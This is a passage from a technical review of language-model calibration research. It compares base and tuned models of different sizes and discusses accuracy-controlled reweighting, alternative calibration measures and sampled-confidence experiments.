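The 1-billion-parameter Gemma was right on 25.5% of the ARC questions, so no temperature could bring its ECE below 0.245. The best temperature lowered it from 0.687 to 0.262. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and test, the search for the best temperature ended at the maximum. Shen describes all eight as within one percentage point of the lowest ECE any temperature could reach, but in the published figures only five are that close, and the other three are 1.5 to 3 points above it.

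This limit comes from rescaling a single number. Applying a very high temperature to four option probabilities would instead lower confidence to 0.25, which is about right for a model that is guessing.

Platt scaling, an older method, avoids the problem by adding a second adjustable number that can shift confidence below 0.5:

$$\log\frac{\hat{c}}{1-\hat{c}} = a\,\log\frac{c}{1-c} + b$$

Platt scaling reduced the same Gemma model's ECE to 0.030. But the model's AUROC stayed at 0.516, because Platt scaling with a positive $a$ keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Shen proves that no correction of this kind can improve the trade-off between how many answers a user accepts and how many of those are wrong. When a model's stated confidence is 95% for almost every answer, recalibration can bring that figure closer to the model's actual accuracy, but it can't show which answers are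 more likely to be wrong.

Shen looked for confidence thresholds above which no more than 20% of answers would be wrong, with a 95% statistical guarantee. Only three of the 22 combinations had one. Two were the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models on ARC, where the thresholds accepted 93.3% and 99.8% of the answers, so the guarantee rested mainly on high accuracy. The third was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen on TruthfulQA, where the model's stated confidence did help separate right answers from wrong ones. The threshold accepted 43.6% of its answers, and 14.2% of those were wrong, compared with 21.5% of all its answers.

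### From tuned-model error to calibration loss

Stated confidence is difficult to compare before and after tuning, partly because base models may not state any. The one base model that Cacioli included gave no confidence when the prompt simply presented a question to continue from. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, did obtain stated confidence from three base models and their tuned versions, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took each model's most probable option as its answer, then asked for the probability that this answer was correct. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge:

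| Test | Accuracy, base → tuned | Mean stated confidence, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.240 → 0.159 |
| MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.166 → 0.237 |

Mean confidence was nearly the same on all three tests, about 0.48 before tuning and 0.91 after. Tuning therefore lowered calibration error (ECE) on the two easier tests, where the model's accuracy was closer to 0.91, and raised it on MMLU, where accuracy was closer to 0.48.

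If accuracy $a$ lies between those two levels and tuning leaves it unchanged, the calibration loss is roughly

$$(0.91 - a) - (a - 0.48) = 1.39 - 2a$$

If the base and tuned models' confidence stayed the same, each extra percentage point of accuracy would lower the calibration loss by 0.02, because the base model would become more underconfident and the tuned model less overconfident. A larger Llama would then appear to lose less calibration, or even gain some, only because it answered more questions correctly. Proskurina and colleagues tested one size per family, so it is unknown whether confidence stays the same as size increases.

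The percentage ratings that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues collected fit this account in two of their three model families. Every model judged the same answers, so the share of correct answers did not rise with model size, and the larger Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models lost more calibration than the smaller ones.

The other two models in the study by Proskurina and colleagues follow Llama's pattern less closely. In all nine combinations of model and test, tuning raised both mean stated confidence and the ECE calculated from answer probabilities, but the ECE of stated confidence fell in six. Tuned Qwen2.5 7B stated only 39% to 69% confidence on average, whereas its median in Shen's experiment was at least 80%. The prompts and most of the questions differed, so the level at which stated confidence settles may not be a fixed property of the model. In Shen's own check, rewording the prompt for three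 of the models on TruthfulQA left the median between 90% and 95%.

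## Small and large tuned models compared at equal accuracy

If small and large tuned models state about the same confidence, comparing them at equal accuracy should remove most of the larger models' calibration advantage. Yang and colleagues developed an accuracy-controlled evaluation framework, ACE, to make this comparison. They applied it to three pairs of small and large models: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), and OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). In five other pairs, they compared a model with itself using more and less reasoning. They included no base models, so their results don't show how much calibration the tuned models lost in tuning.

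The models answered questions from five tests. FreshQA (600 questions) and TriviaQA (1,500) contain factual questions, GPQA Diamond (198) has expert-level science questions, and LiveBench (200) has reasoning problems. The researchers also used the computer science, chemistry and physics questions (2,841) from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They measured each model's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, its P(True), and its confidence estimated from ten sampled responses.

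Before any correction, the differences in accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) had a correlation of −0.67 across 40 combinations of model pair and test (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). A larger lead in accuracy tended to come with a larger lead in calibration. Either the accuracy confound or a real tendency for more accurate models to assign confidence better would produce this pattern. ACE tries to separate these two explanations in three ways.

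### Three ways to equalise accuracy

The simplest comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Both models have the same accuracy on these questions, so any difference in ECE must come from their confidence. On FreshQA, this keeps 446 of the 600 questions for the Qwen2.5 pair. Based on the published accuracies, both models were right on about 103 of these and wrong on about 343. The comparison discards about 129 questions that only the large model got right and 25 that only the small one did. Across all pairs and tests, it keeps 55% to 93% of the questions.

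Reweighting keeps every question but changes how much each one counts. Suppose the stronger model has accuracy $a_A$ and the weaker one $a_B$. Each of the stronger model's answers then gets the weight

$$w_i = \begin{cases} a_B / a_A & \text{if the answer is right} \\ (1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

On FreshQA, the large Qwen2.5 was right 38.7% of the time and the small one 21.4%. Each right answer from the large model gets a weight of 0.55 and each wrong one 1.28, which lowers its weighted accuracy to 21.4%. The small model's answers keep a weight of 1. ECE is then calculated as usual, but with weighted averages in each bin.

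Yang and colleagues derive how much accuracy alone can change ECE. If $\mu_1$ is a model's mean confidence on right answers and $\mu_0$ its mean confidence on wrong ones, and the model is overconfident in every bin, reweighting raises its ECE by

$$(a_A - a_B)(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

A model that is equally confident in its right and wrong answers has $\mu_1 = \mu_0$, so its ECE rises by the full difference in accuracy. If a model is more confident when it is right, its ECE rises by less.

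In the remaining comparison, both models rate the same pool of candidate answers to each question, so the share of right answers is the same for both. Each model therefore also rates answers that the other produced. This changes what the test measures, because a model may judge the other model's answers differently from its own.

### What remains of the larger models' lead

On FreshQA with stated confidence, the correction erased the large Qwen2.5's lead. Before reweighting, the small model had an ECE of 0.533 and the large one 0.423. After reweighting, the figures were 0.568 and 0.584, which put the small model slightly ahead. The large model's two ECEs imply that its stated confidence averaged about 85% when it was right and 78% when it was wrong. Its confidence therefore did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, and almost all of its lead came from being right more often.

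The difference of 0.016 after reweighting is too small to show that the small model was better calibrated, since the Brier scores imply a standard error of about 0.015 for that difference. The small model's ECE also changed without explanation. It should have stayed at 0.533, because the reweighting used the small model's accuracy as its target. Using 0.533 would put the large model further behind, so the large model has no lead with either value.

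The next table shows how much lower the larger model's ECE was than the smaller model's, based on stated confidence, before and after each correction. A negative number means the smaller model was better calibrated.

| Test and family | Accuracy, small / large | Raw lead | Shared outcomes | Reweighted | Same candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, Qwen2.5 | 21.4% / 38.7% | 0.110 | −0.015 | −0.016 | 0.072 |
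| FreshQA, Llama 3.1 | 32.1% / 49.3% | 0.179 | −0.039 | −0.047 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 | 41.4% / 71.7% | 0.122 | −0.006 | −0.072 | 0.098 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 | 59.9% / 79.1% | 0.110 | −0.001 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5 | 33.3% / 50.0% | 0.136 | −0.025 | 0.000 | 0.069 |
| GPQA, Llama 3.1 | 18.7% / 39.9% | 0.182 | 0.082 | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| LiveBench, Qwen2.5 | 17.0% / 36.5% | 0.162 | −0.027 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
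| LiveBench, Llama 3.1 | 9.5% / 22.5% | 0.192 | 0.115 | 0.127 | 0.190 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 | 49.0% / 71.6% | 0.218 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.030 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 | 31.6% / 57.6% | 0.288 | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.190 |

The larger models' average lead falls from 0.17 to 0.03 with reweighting and to 0.02 on shared outcomes. In Qwen2.5, either correction removes almost all of the lead. In Llama, the larger model loses its lead on the two factual tests but keeps between 45% and 73% of it on the other three. Higher accuracy therefore explains most, but not all, of the larger models' advantage in stated confidence.

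The two zeros for Qwen2.5 may come from one model's figures being copied into the other's row by mistake. In both cases, the two models' published reweighted Brier scores are also identical, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

When both models rated the same candidates, the larger one was better calibrated in all ten comparisons, by 0.10 on average. This is the study's best evidence that larger tuned models state their confidence more accurately. The difference probably comes from their greater knowledge, which helps them recognise wrong answers, including those a smaller model proposed.

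With P(True), the larger model's advantage was less robust. It had the lower raw ECE in seven of the ten Qwen2.5 and Llama comparisons, but in only one after reweighting. When both models in a pair judged the same candidates, the larger Qwen2.5 was better calibrated on all five tests and the larger Llama on two of five.

Yang and colleagues also tried tasks that give partial credit. They asked both Qwen2.5 models what fraction of a prompt's instructions they had followed, or what fraction of a programming problem's test cases their code would pass. The larger model's raw ECE was lower by 0.058 on instructions and 0.080 on code. After reweighting, it was higher by 0.031 and 0.085.

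### GPT-OSS and sampled confidence

GPT-OSS appears to be the clearest exception on FreshQA. The larger model's stated confidence had a raw ECE of 0.372, against 0.478 for the smaller one, and the published reweighted figures are 0.384 and 0.518. But reweighting should have left the smaller model's ECE unchanged, since it was the less accurate of the two. Both models' reweighted figures also match those in another comparison, between high and low reasoning effort within each model. Each model thus seems to have been matched in accuracy to its own low-effort version rather than to the other model.

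The larger GPT-OSS still keeps its advantage in a corrected comparison. It was right 47.8% of the time and the smaller one 40.1%, so reweighting could raise the larger model's ECE by at most 0.077, to 0.449. This bound assumes that the larger model was overconfident throughout and at least as confident when right as when wrong. Its advantage is therefore at least 0.029, though it could be much smaller than the published 0.133. The table above omits GPT-OSS because the same repetition affects it on all five tests.

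With sampled confidence, the larger models had higher ECE than the smaller ones on FreshQA, even before correction. ECE rose with model size from 0.244 to 0.299 in Qwen2.5, from 0.141 to 0.235 in Llama and from 0.183 to 0.265 in GPT-OSS. The larger models' sampled answers agreed with each other more often, and this agreement increased more than accuracy did. By contrast, on the other four tests, the larger model had lower raw ECE in eight of 12 comparisons, higher in three and the same in one.

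### How reliable are the reversals?

Yang and colleagues define a ranking reversal as a case where the model that looks better calibrated on raw figures looks worse after the correction. For pairs of small and large models, they report reversal rates from 0% to 53%, depending on the type of confidence, the error measure and the correction. The average over all settings was about 36%.

A rate of 53% would mean reversals in eight of the 15 combinations of size pair and test. They report this rate for stated confidence with reweighted ECE, among other settings, but their detailed tables show only five reversals there, plus the two suspicious ties. Two of the five involve the GPT-OSS figures, and in both the larger model gains from the correction. The 53% is therefore better treated as a rough upper figure than as an exact count.

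To test whether chance could explain the reversals, the researchers ran a bootstrap, redrawing the questions with replacement 2,000 times and recalculating every comparison. It covered all eight model pairs, including the five that differed only in reasoning, and both ECE and the Brier score. Of 720 comparisons, 265 showed a reversal in the original data, and 122 of those (46%) remained reversals in at least 95% of the resamples. The median reversal persisted in 91.9% of resamples.

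Fewer reversals meet a stricter criterion, which requires the 95% confidence intervals of both the raw and the corrected difference to exclude zero, on opposite sides. Yang and colleagues looked at 120 combinations of model pair, test and type of confidence. For ECE, 86 combinations had a reversal under at least one of the three corrections, but only 31 had one that met the stricter criterion. For the Brier score, the numbers were 84 and 45. Reversals are thus common, but in most cases the data do not firmly establish that the other model is better calibrated.

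Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points, but above 10 points they did not become steadily more frequent as the difference grew. All ten pairs in the table above differ by at least 13 points.

### Why equal accuracy can be unfair

Reweighting two models' results to the same accuracy can make the more accurate model look poorly calibrated. Suppose a strong model is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time, while a weak model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Reweighting the strong model's results to 60% accuracy leaves its confidence at 90%, so its ECE rises to 0.30. The weak model's ECE is still zero, so the reweighting alone makes it look far better calibrated than the strong model.

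*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that the same problem arises in forecasting, where judging forecasts by selected outcomes can discredit even a perfect forecaster. In one simulation, the best possible forecast had a much smaller average error overall than one that was always far too high (0.64 against 2.51), but a larger average error on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.35 against 1.16). Checking forecasts only after disasters therefore rewards forecasters who always predict disaster.

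Weighting by outcome has the same effect. The Brier score is normally a proper score, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome destroys this property. For an answer with a true probability $p$ of being right, the confidence that gets the best weighted score is

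$$p' = \frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the weights on right and wrong answers. In the example, $w_1$ is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and $w_0$ is 0.4/0.1, or 4. An honest confidence of 0.9 then scores worse than a confidence of 0.6. The strong model could only do well by understating its chances.

It is possible to work out how large this penalty is for any perfectly calibrated model. In such a model, the difference between mean confidence on right and wrong answers depends only on its accuracy $a$ and its Brier score. Combining this with the formula that Yang and colleagues derive gives the ECE that reweighting to accuracy $t$ would create from nothing:

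$$\text{ECE created by reweighting} = (a - t)\,\frac{\text{Brier}}{a(1-a)}$$

A model with the same confidence in every answer has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, so its penalty is the full difference in accuracy, as in the example. A model that is good at separating right answers from wrong ones has a lower Brier score and a smaller penalty. This agrees with Lerch and colleagues' finding that the dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict.

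The penalty is large enough to explain some of the published reversals. On MMLU-Pro with sampled confidence, the larger Qwen2.5 had a raw ECE of 0.063 and the smaller one 0.136. After reweighting, the larger one's ECE was 0.194, so the ranking reversed. But a perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy and Brier score as the larger one would have had an ECE of 0.142 after reweighting, and would also have ranked below the smaller model. In Llama, the larger model's ECE went from 0.050 to 0.158, and the smaller one's was about 0.067. A perfectly calibrated model in the larger one's place would have had 0.139, so neither reversal is evidence that the larger model was worse calibrated.

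The objection is weaker for stated confidence, because the larger models were already far from calibrated. The comparison there depends on whether their confidence would have fallen on harder questions. Reweighting assumes it would fall only because right answers become rarer. A rough check is whether the larger models were less confident on the tests they found harder. The table estimates mean confidence as accuracy plus raw ECE, which is correct if a model is overconfident at every confidence level.

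| Test | Qwen2.5 72B, accuracy | Qwen2.5 72B, mean confidence | Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 70B, mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 36.5% | 94% | 22.5% | 76% |
| FreshQA | 38.7% | 81% | 49.3% | 82% |
| GPQA | 50.0% | 91% | 39.9% | 85% |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.6% | 95% | 57.6% | 86% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 92% | 79.1% | 98% |

Qwen2.5 was about as confident on LiveBench, where it was right 36.5% of the time, as on MMLU-Pro, where it was right almost twice as often. Its confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so the assumption behind reweighting looks reasonable, as does the conclusion that its lead came from accuracy. Llama's confidence fell on harder tests, but by much less than its accuracy. Reweighting may therefore be biased somewhat against the larger Llama, which makes the lead it kept on three tests more convincing. This check is only suggestive, because the tests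 also differ in subject and format.

### Different corrections, different faults

Yang and colleagues state two assumptions behind reweighting. The first is that each model gets some questions right and some wrong, which is almost always true. The second is that confidence in right answers stays comparable when accuracy changes, and so does confidence in wrong answers. The 90% model breaks the second assumption, because a well-calibrated model would be less confident in all its answers if the questions were harder.

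They justify the weights by analogy with causal inference, where researchers reweight patients so that treated and untreated groups are alike in age or health. Here the model is the treatment and correctness is the trait to balance. But age comes before treatment, whereas correctness is a result of which model answered, so balancing it may remove part of the effect of size along with the confound. If larger models are better calibrated because they have learned more, the comparison won't show that advantage once the benefit of that learning is removed.

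The choice of target accuracy can also change which model scores better. Suppose a large model is 90% confident when right and 80% confident when wrong, while a small one is always 70% confident. At a common accuracy of 40%, the large model's Brier score is 0.39 and the small model's is 0.33, so the small model is better (lower scores are better). At 80%, the scores are 0.14 and 0.17, so the large model is better. Reweighting the stronger model's results down to the weaker model's accuracy, as Yang and colleagues do, is a reasonable convention, but reweighting the weaker model's results up could give a different ranking.

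Keeping only shared outcomes, where both models are right or both are wrong, penalises the weak model instead. In the example of the two perfectly calibrated models, if the weak one misses every question the strong one misses, then out of 100 questions both get 60 right and 10 wrong, and the other 30 drop out. Accuracy on the remaining 70 is 86%, so the strong model's 90% confidence gives an ECE of 0.04, while the weak model's 60% gives 0.26.

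Having the models rate the same candidate answers avoids both faults because it does not select or weight answers by whether a model got them right. A model that gives well-calibrated probabilities for all the candidates keeps an ECE near zero. However, the result is less informative about ordinary use, in which a model reports confidence only in its own answer.

Yang and colleagues advise reading the three comparisons together, with reweighting as the default, shared outcomes as a check on it, and the same-candidates comparison as a diagnostic that does not replace calibration on a model's own answers. Reweighting and shared outcomes gave the same result on whether to reverse a ranking in 79.2% of cases, but this is less reassuring because both rely on sorting answers by outcome. For judging whether size itself helps, there is a good case for giving the same-candidates comparison more weight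 than Yang and colleagues do.

### Measures that do not need a matched partner

Other researchers have tried to build the correction into the error measure. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, proposed MacroCE, which averages a model's error on right answers and its error on wrong ones, giving the two groups equal weight:

$$\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-\mu_1) + \mu_0\bigr]$$

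When answers were resampled so that accuracy was 10%, 50% or 90%, ECE before recalibration varied greatly, while MacroCE varied much less. Temperature scaling cut one question-answering system's ECE from 0.271 to 0.040 but its MacroCE only from 0.436 to 0.425, because the system's confidence still differed little between right and wrong answers.

MacroCE gives the 90% model and the 60% model the same score, 0.5, as it does any model that gives every answer the same confidence. Such a model can be perfectly calibrated, so MacroCE measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones rather than calibration. The large Qwen2.5's stated confidence on FreshQA works out to a MacroCE of about 0.47, barely better than no separation.

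*When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration* (Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration with a score that balances right and wrong answers within each confidence bin. In text classification, language models sometimes had better ECE and Brier scores than logistic regression, a simpler method with a good record on calibration. On the balanced score, the language models did substantially worse than logistic regression, because their many right answers no longer hid their severe overconfidence on the wrong ones.

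Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, offer a calibration measure that depends less on how a model's confidence is distributed and ranks models more consistently. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, show that trivial adjustments can produce excellent calibration scores. They recommend reporting a measure of overall predictive quality, such as negative log-likelihood, alongside calibration and accuracy.

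Psychologists face a similar problem when they study how well people judge their own knowledge. One of their measures, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, compares how well a person's confidence tracks correctness with how well it could, given their performance. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends this ratio for AI systems where possible, but notes that recent work has challenged the claim that it is independent of accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that it does not suit open-ended questions because it requires a choice between two alternatives. He instead measures the fraction of the uncertainty about whether a model is right that its confidence removes.

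### Applying the method to base and tuned pairs

Cacioli's four models include the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. On TriviaQA, tuning raised accuracy from 47.8% to 58.4%, while the share of uncertainty that confidence removed fell from 0.300 to 0.263. On another set of factual questions, that share rose slightly, from 0.145 to 0.157. Tuning therefore had little consistent effect on how informative the confidence was. This fits with Kadavath and colleagues' earlier finding that a single temperature could largely repair their tuned models' calibration. Because both versions are the same size, comparing them can't show whether the effect of tuning depends on size.

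These corrections depend heavily on accurate marking, as the same study shows. An earlier version reported that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence. But its automatic marker had rejected many correct answers that were part of a longer sentence, which understated that model's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. After Cacioli corrected the marking, the model's confidence ranked third of four instead of first. Base and tuned models often differ in the length of their answers, so a similar marking error could easily distort a comparison between them.

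ACE should work better for comparing a tuned model with its base than for comparing two model sizes, because the accuracies are closer. Yang and colleagues found reversals more common when accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points. In the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, tuning with the chat template raised accuracy by 1.5 to 8.7 points.

In the six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the tuned models were more accurate than their bases, so reweighting them to the base model's accuracy would make the calibration loss larger. If the tuned model is overconfident throughout, the increase is at most the difference in accuracy, so the loss at equal accuracy lies between the measured loss and the measured loss plus that difference.

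| Model | Raw calibration loss | Highest loss after reweighting to base accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.100 | 0.163 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.052 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.199 | 0.252 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.098 | 0.115 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.360 | 0.446 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.158 |

Whatever the true values within these ranges, the smaller Qwen3 and Gemma models lost more calibration than the larger ones. For Llama, the two sizes' ranges barely overlap. The accuracy gained in tuning therefore does not explain why the smaller models lost more calibration on option probabilities. But this correction does not adjust for the large difference in accuracy between the two sizes.

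Reweighting all four models in a family to one accuracy would address that difference, but it would make the large model's calibration loss look smaller by raising the large base model's ECE. In Gemma 3, the small base model had an accuracy of 49.5%. If all four models were reweighted to that accuracy, each tuned model would have an ECE of about 0.50, because both were almost fully certain of their answers. The large base model had an accuracy of 73.0%, and a perfectly calibrated model with its Brier score would get an ECE of 0.17 from the reweighting alone. The large model's calibration loss would then be about 0.33, even if tuning had taken it from perfect calibration to near-certainty.

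A fairer way to match accuracy across model sizes would be to choose the questions before looking at the tested models' answers. Researchers could rate each question's difficulty using the results of unrelated models, then give the larger pair a harder set on which its accuracy matches the smaller pair's. A well-calibrated model could lower its confidence on the harder questions, so it would avoid the penalty that reweighting imposes. The two sets would need to be similar in subject and format.

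Calibration losses can also be compared by having every model judge the same candidate answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in effect did this when they asked models for their confidence in each of the four MMLU options. When answers were presented as the model's own, the larger model lost more calibration than the smaller one in Llama and Qwen3 but less in Gemma.

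## Confidence measured by sampling many answers

When confidence is measured by sampling, small and large base models start with nearly the same calibration error, which makes it easier to compare how much calibration they lose in alignment tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that almost all base models, from the smallest to the largest, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

### From fifty answers to one confidence

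The experiments covered base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. (Gemini, Google's commercial family, appears in the paper's text, but the list of models includes only Gemma, the open one.) The experiments used up to 10,000 questions from each of GSM8K, TriviaQA, SimpleQA and OpenMathInstruct-2, the last of which is mainly competition-level mathematics.

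Every prompt included five solved examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. Only mathematics prompts used chains of thought. The model answered each question 50 times at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. A program or a second language model then grouped the responses by meaning, and the model's confidence was the share of responses in the largest group. The model counted as right if that group's answer was right, so its accuracy is that of a vote, which can be much higher than that of a single response.

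Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE, which averages over nearby confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins. Its values are roughly comparable to those of ordinary ECE with bins 0.05 wide. They tested more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and question set.

### Why pre-training should calibrate models of any size

Pre-training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text. Consider a group of questions on which a model's sampled confidence is $c$ and its accuracy is $a$. Now multiply the probability of every response in the largest group by $e^{\tau}$, and rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The average penalty changes by

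$$\Delta(\tau) = \log\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\,\tau$$

The slope of this expression at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive, so a small negative $\tau$ lowers the penalty. If the model is underconfident, a small positive $\tau$ lowers it. The penalty is already at its minimum only when $c = a$. For the model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, correcting the confidence would lower the penalty by about 0.023 per question.

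This argument does not depend on model size. A small model answers fewer questions correctly, but pre-training should also spread its responses over more answers, which keeps its confidence close to its accuracy.

Size could still matter indirectly, because the argument requires that a model can roughly predict its answer before it writes the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA to train a copy of each model to immediately give the answers the original would reach in each of the three styles. The copy only had to reproduce how often the original gave each answer, whether right or wrong.

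The original was well calibrated where the copy could do this well. The copies did badly on chains of thought, because the original reached its answer only by reasoning. They also did badly when the 0.5-billion-parameter model answered in full sentences. Calibration was poor in both cases. Very small models may therefore be worse calibrated when the wording of the answer can vary, but one case is not enough to establish a trend.

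The same theory could explain why base language models differ from the image classifiers in which Guo and colleagues saw overconfidence grow with network size. Classifier developers care mostly about accuracy and often keep training after the prediction penalty on new data starts to rise, whereas language model developers watch that penalty closely and stop before it rises, whatever the model's size.

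### Why reinforcement learning need not preserve it

A reward for right answers creates a different incentive. Suppose that on a certain kind of question answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and that the model cannot tell which case it is in. If it gives A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

This is highest at $q = 1$. A model trained to that point would give A every time, with a sampled confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. The pre-training penalty is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where the model is calibrated. Developers usually stop reinforcement learning well before $q = 1$ or penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point.

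The fully trained model in this example has an error of 0.40, which equals its error ceiling. If reinforcement learning brought models of every size to their ceilings, the accuracy confound would explain the whole difference in error between them.

Two papers support this account by changing the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, and that adding a Brier score for the model's stated confidence to the reward improves it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) targets sampled confidence directly by rewarding agreement among a model's correct responses and disagreement among its incorrect ones.

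Instruction tuning on example responses keeps the pre-training penalty, so the theory gives no reason to expect the same damage from it. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three stages of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. However, the penalty calibrates a model to the text it trains on. If another model wrote the example responses, the tuned model learns how often that model gives each answer, which may not be how often the answer is right. In the abstract of their later conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the damage to instruction-tuning procedures in general, not only to reinforcement learning.

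### Base models that answer directly

To compare models by size, Nakkiran and colleagues plotted each model's calibration error against its accuracy. They used accuracy as a proxy for overall scale because developers rarely publish how much data and computation went into a model.

Among base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence, accuracy and calibration error were not correlated. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. The accuracy confound cannot explain this result, because it would make the more accurate models look better calibrated. The errors were also well below their maximum possible values. A base model that is right 20% of the time could have an error of 0.80 if it were fully confident in every answer, so an error of about 0.02 means its confidence was low.

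This differs from multiple-choice tests, where larger base models were mostly better calibrated than smaller ones. Calibration on the sampled answers may have had little room to improve.

Accuracy is an imperfect stand-in for parameter count. The models included Qwen2.5-Math, a specialised series that may be more accurate on mathematics than much larger general models, and the plots combine several families. A weak effect of size within one family could go unnoticed, though the errors were so small that any such effect would have to be small in absolute terms.

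### Overconfident and underconfident answers

Tuned models, and base models that used a chain of thought, were often miscalibrated, sometimes overconfident and sometimes underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore separated the combinations of model type, answer style and question set that were mostly overconfident from those that were mostly underconfident.

In the overconfident group, calibration error had little correlation with accuracy beyond what the error ceiling imposes. Apart from this effect, more capable tuned models showed little sign of being better or worse calibrated.

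The underconfident group consisted of base models reasoning through mathematics problems and tuned models reasoning through GSM8K. Voting can cause this underconfidence. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of thought end in the right answer and the other 20 end in different wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but the confidence is only 0.6. If every question went this way, the model would have 100% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.40.

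The ceiling of 1 minus accuracy does not apply to such a model. If it is underconfident at every confidence level, its error is accuracy minus mean confidence, so higher accuracy allows a larger error. Nakkiran and colleagues again saw little correlation overall, except that errors tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%, a pattern they were unsure was robust. The decline is not mathematically necessary. A likely reason for it is that the strongest models reach the same answer in nearly every attempt.

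### What a flat starting point implies for the loss

If the small and large base models have the same error, it cancels when their losses are compared:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{large}} - \text{loss}_{\text{small}} = \text{ECE}_{\text{tuned, large}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{tuned, small}}$$

Any trend with size must then come from the tuned models. The argument that large models lose more calibration because they start out better calibrated therefore doesn't apply here. Plaut and colleagues' reasoning depends on that initial difference, which they took from multiple-choice tests, so it does not carry over to sampled confidence.

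If the tuned models are overconfident and their confidence is near its ceiling, the larger ones will have lost less calibration because they are more accurate. When confidence is well below the ceiling, the plots give no reason to expect a difference in either direction. A difficult test such as SimpleQA leaves more room below the ceiling than an easy one, so size could appear to help on one test and not on another.

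Studies of tuned models alone would also be more informative if calibration did not vary with model size before tuning. Yang and colleagues found that the larger model in each of their three pairs had the higher sampled-confidence error on FreshQA, though usually not on their other tests. If the base models were equally well calibrated, the larger models lost more calibration on FreshQA. But they tested no base models, and they defined sampled confidence differently.

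### Three matched pairs

Nakkiran and colleagues also published reliability diagrams for individual models, which allow a direct comparison of base and tuned versions. The table gives the calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 and the increase from base to tuned, calculated from those errors. Alibaba tuned all three models the same way, by distilling from larger ones.

| Answer style and model | Base error | Tuned error | Added error |
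|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, 4B | 0.017 | 0.490 | 0.473 |
| Sentence, 8B | 0.031 | 0.507 | 0.476 |
| Sentence, 14B | 0.024 | 0.504 | 0.480 |
| Chain of thought, 4B | 0.230 | 0.099 | −0.131 |
| Chain of thought, 8B | 0.203 | 0.126 | −0.077 |
| Chain of thought, 14B | 0.202 | 0.154 | −0.048 |

When the models answered in a sentence, tuning harmed calibration almost equally at each size. With 10,000 questions, the difference between two losses has a standard error of at most about 0.01, so the increase from 0.473 to 0.480 could be chance. If the 14B model was more accurate than the 4B model, as its size would suggest, its confidence must also have been higher by about the same amount.

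The ratio of tuned error to base error is unstable because the base errors are so close to zero. Tuning multiplied the error by 29 in the 4B model, 16 in the 8B and 21 in the 14B.

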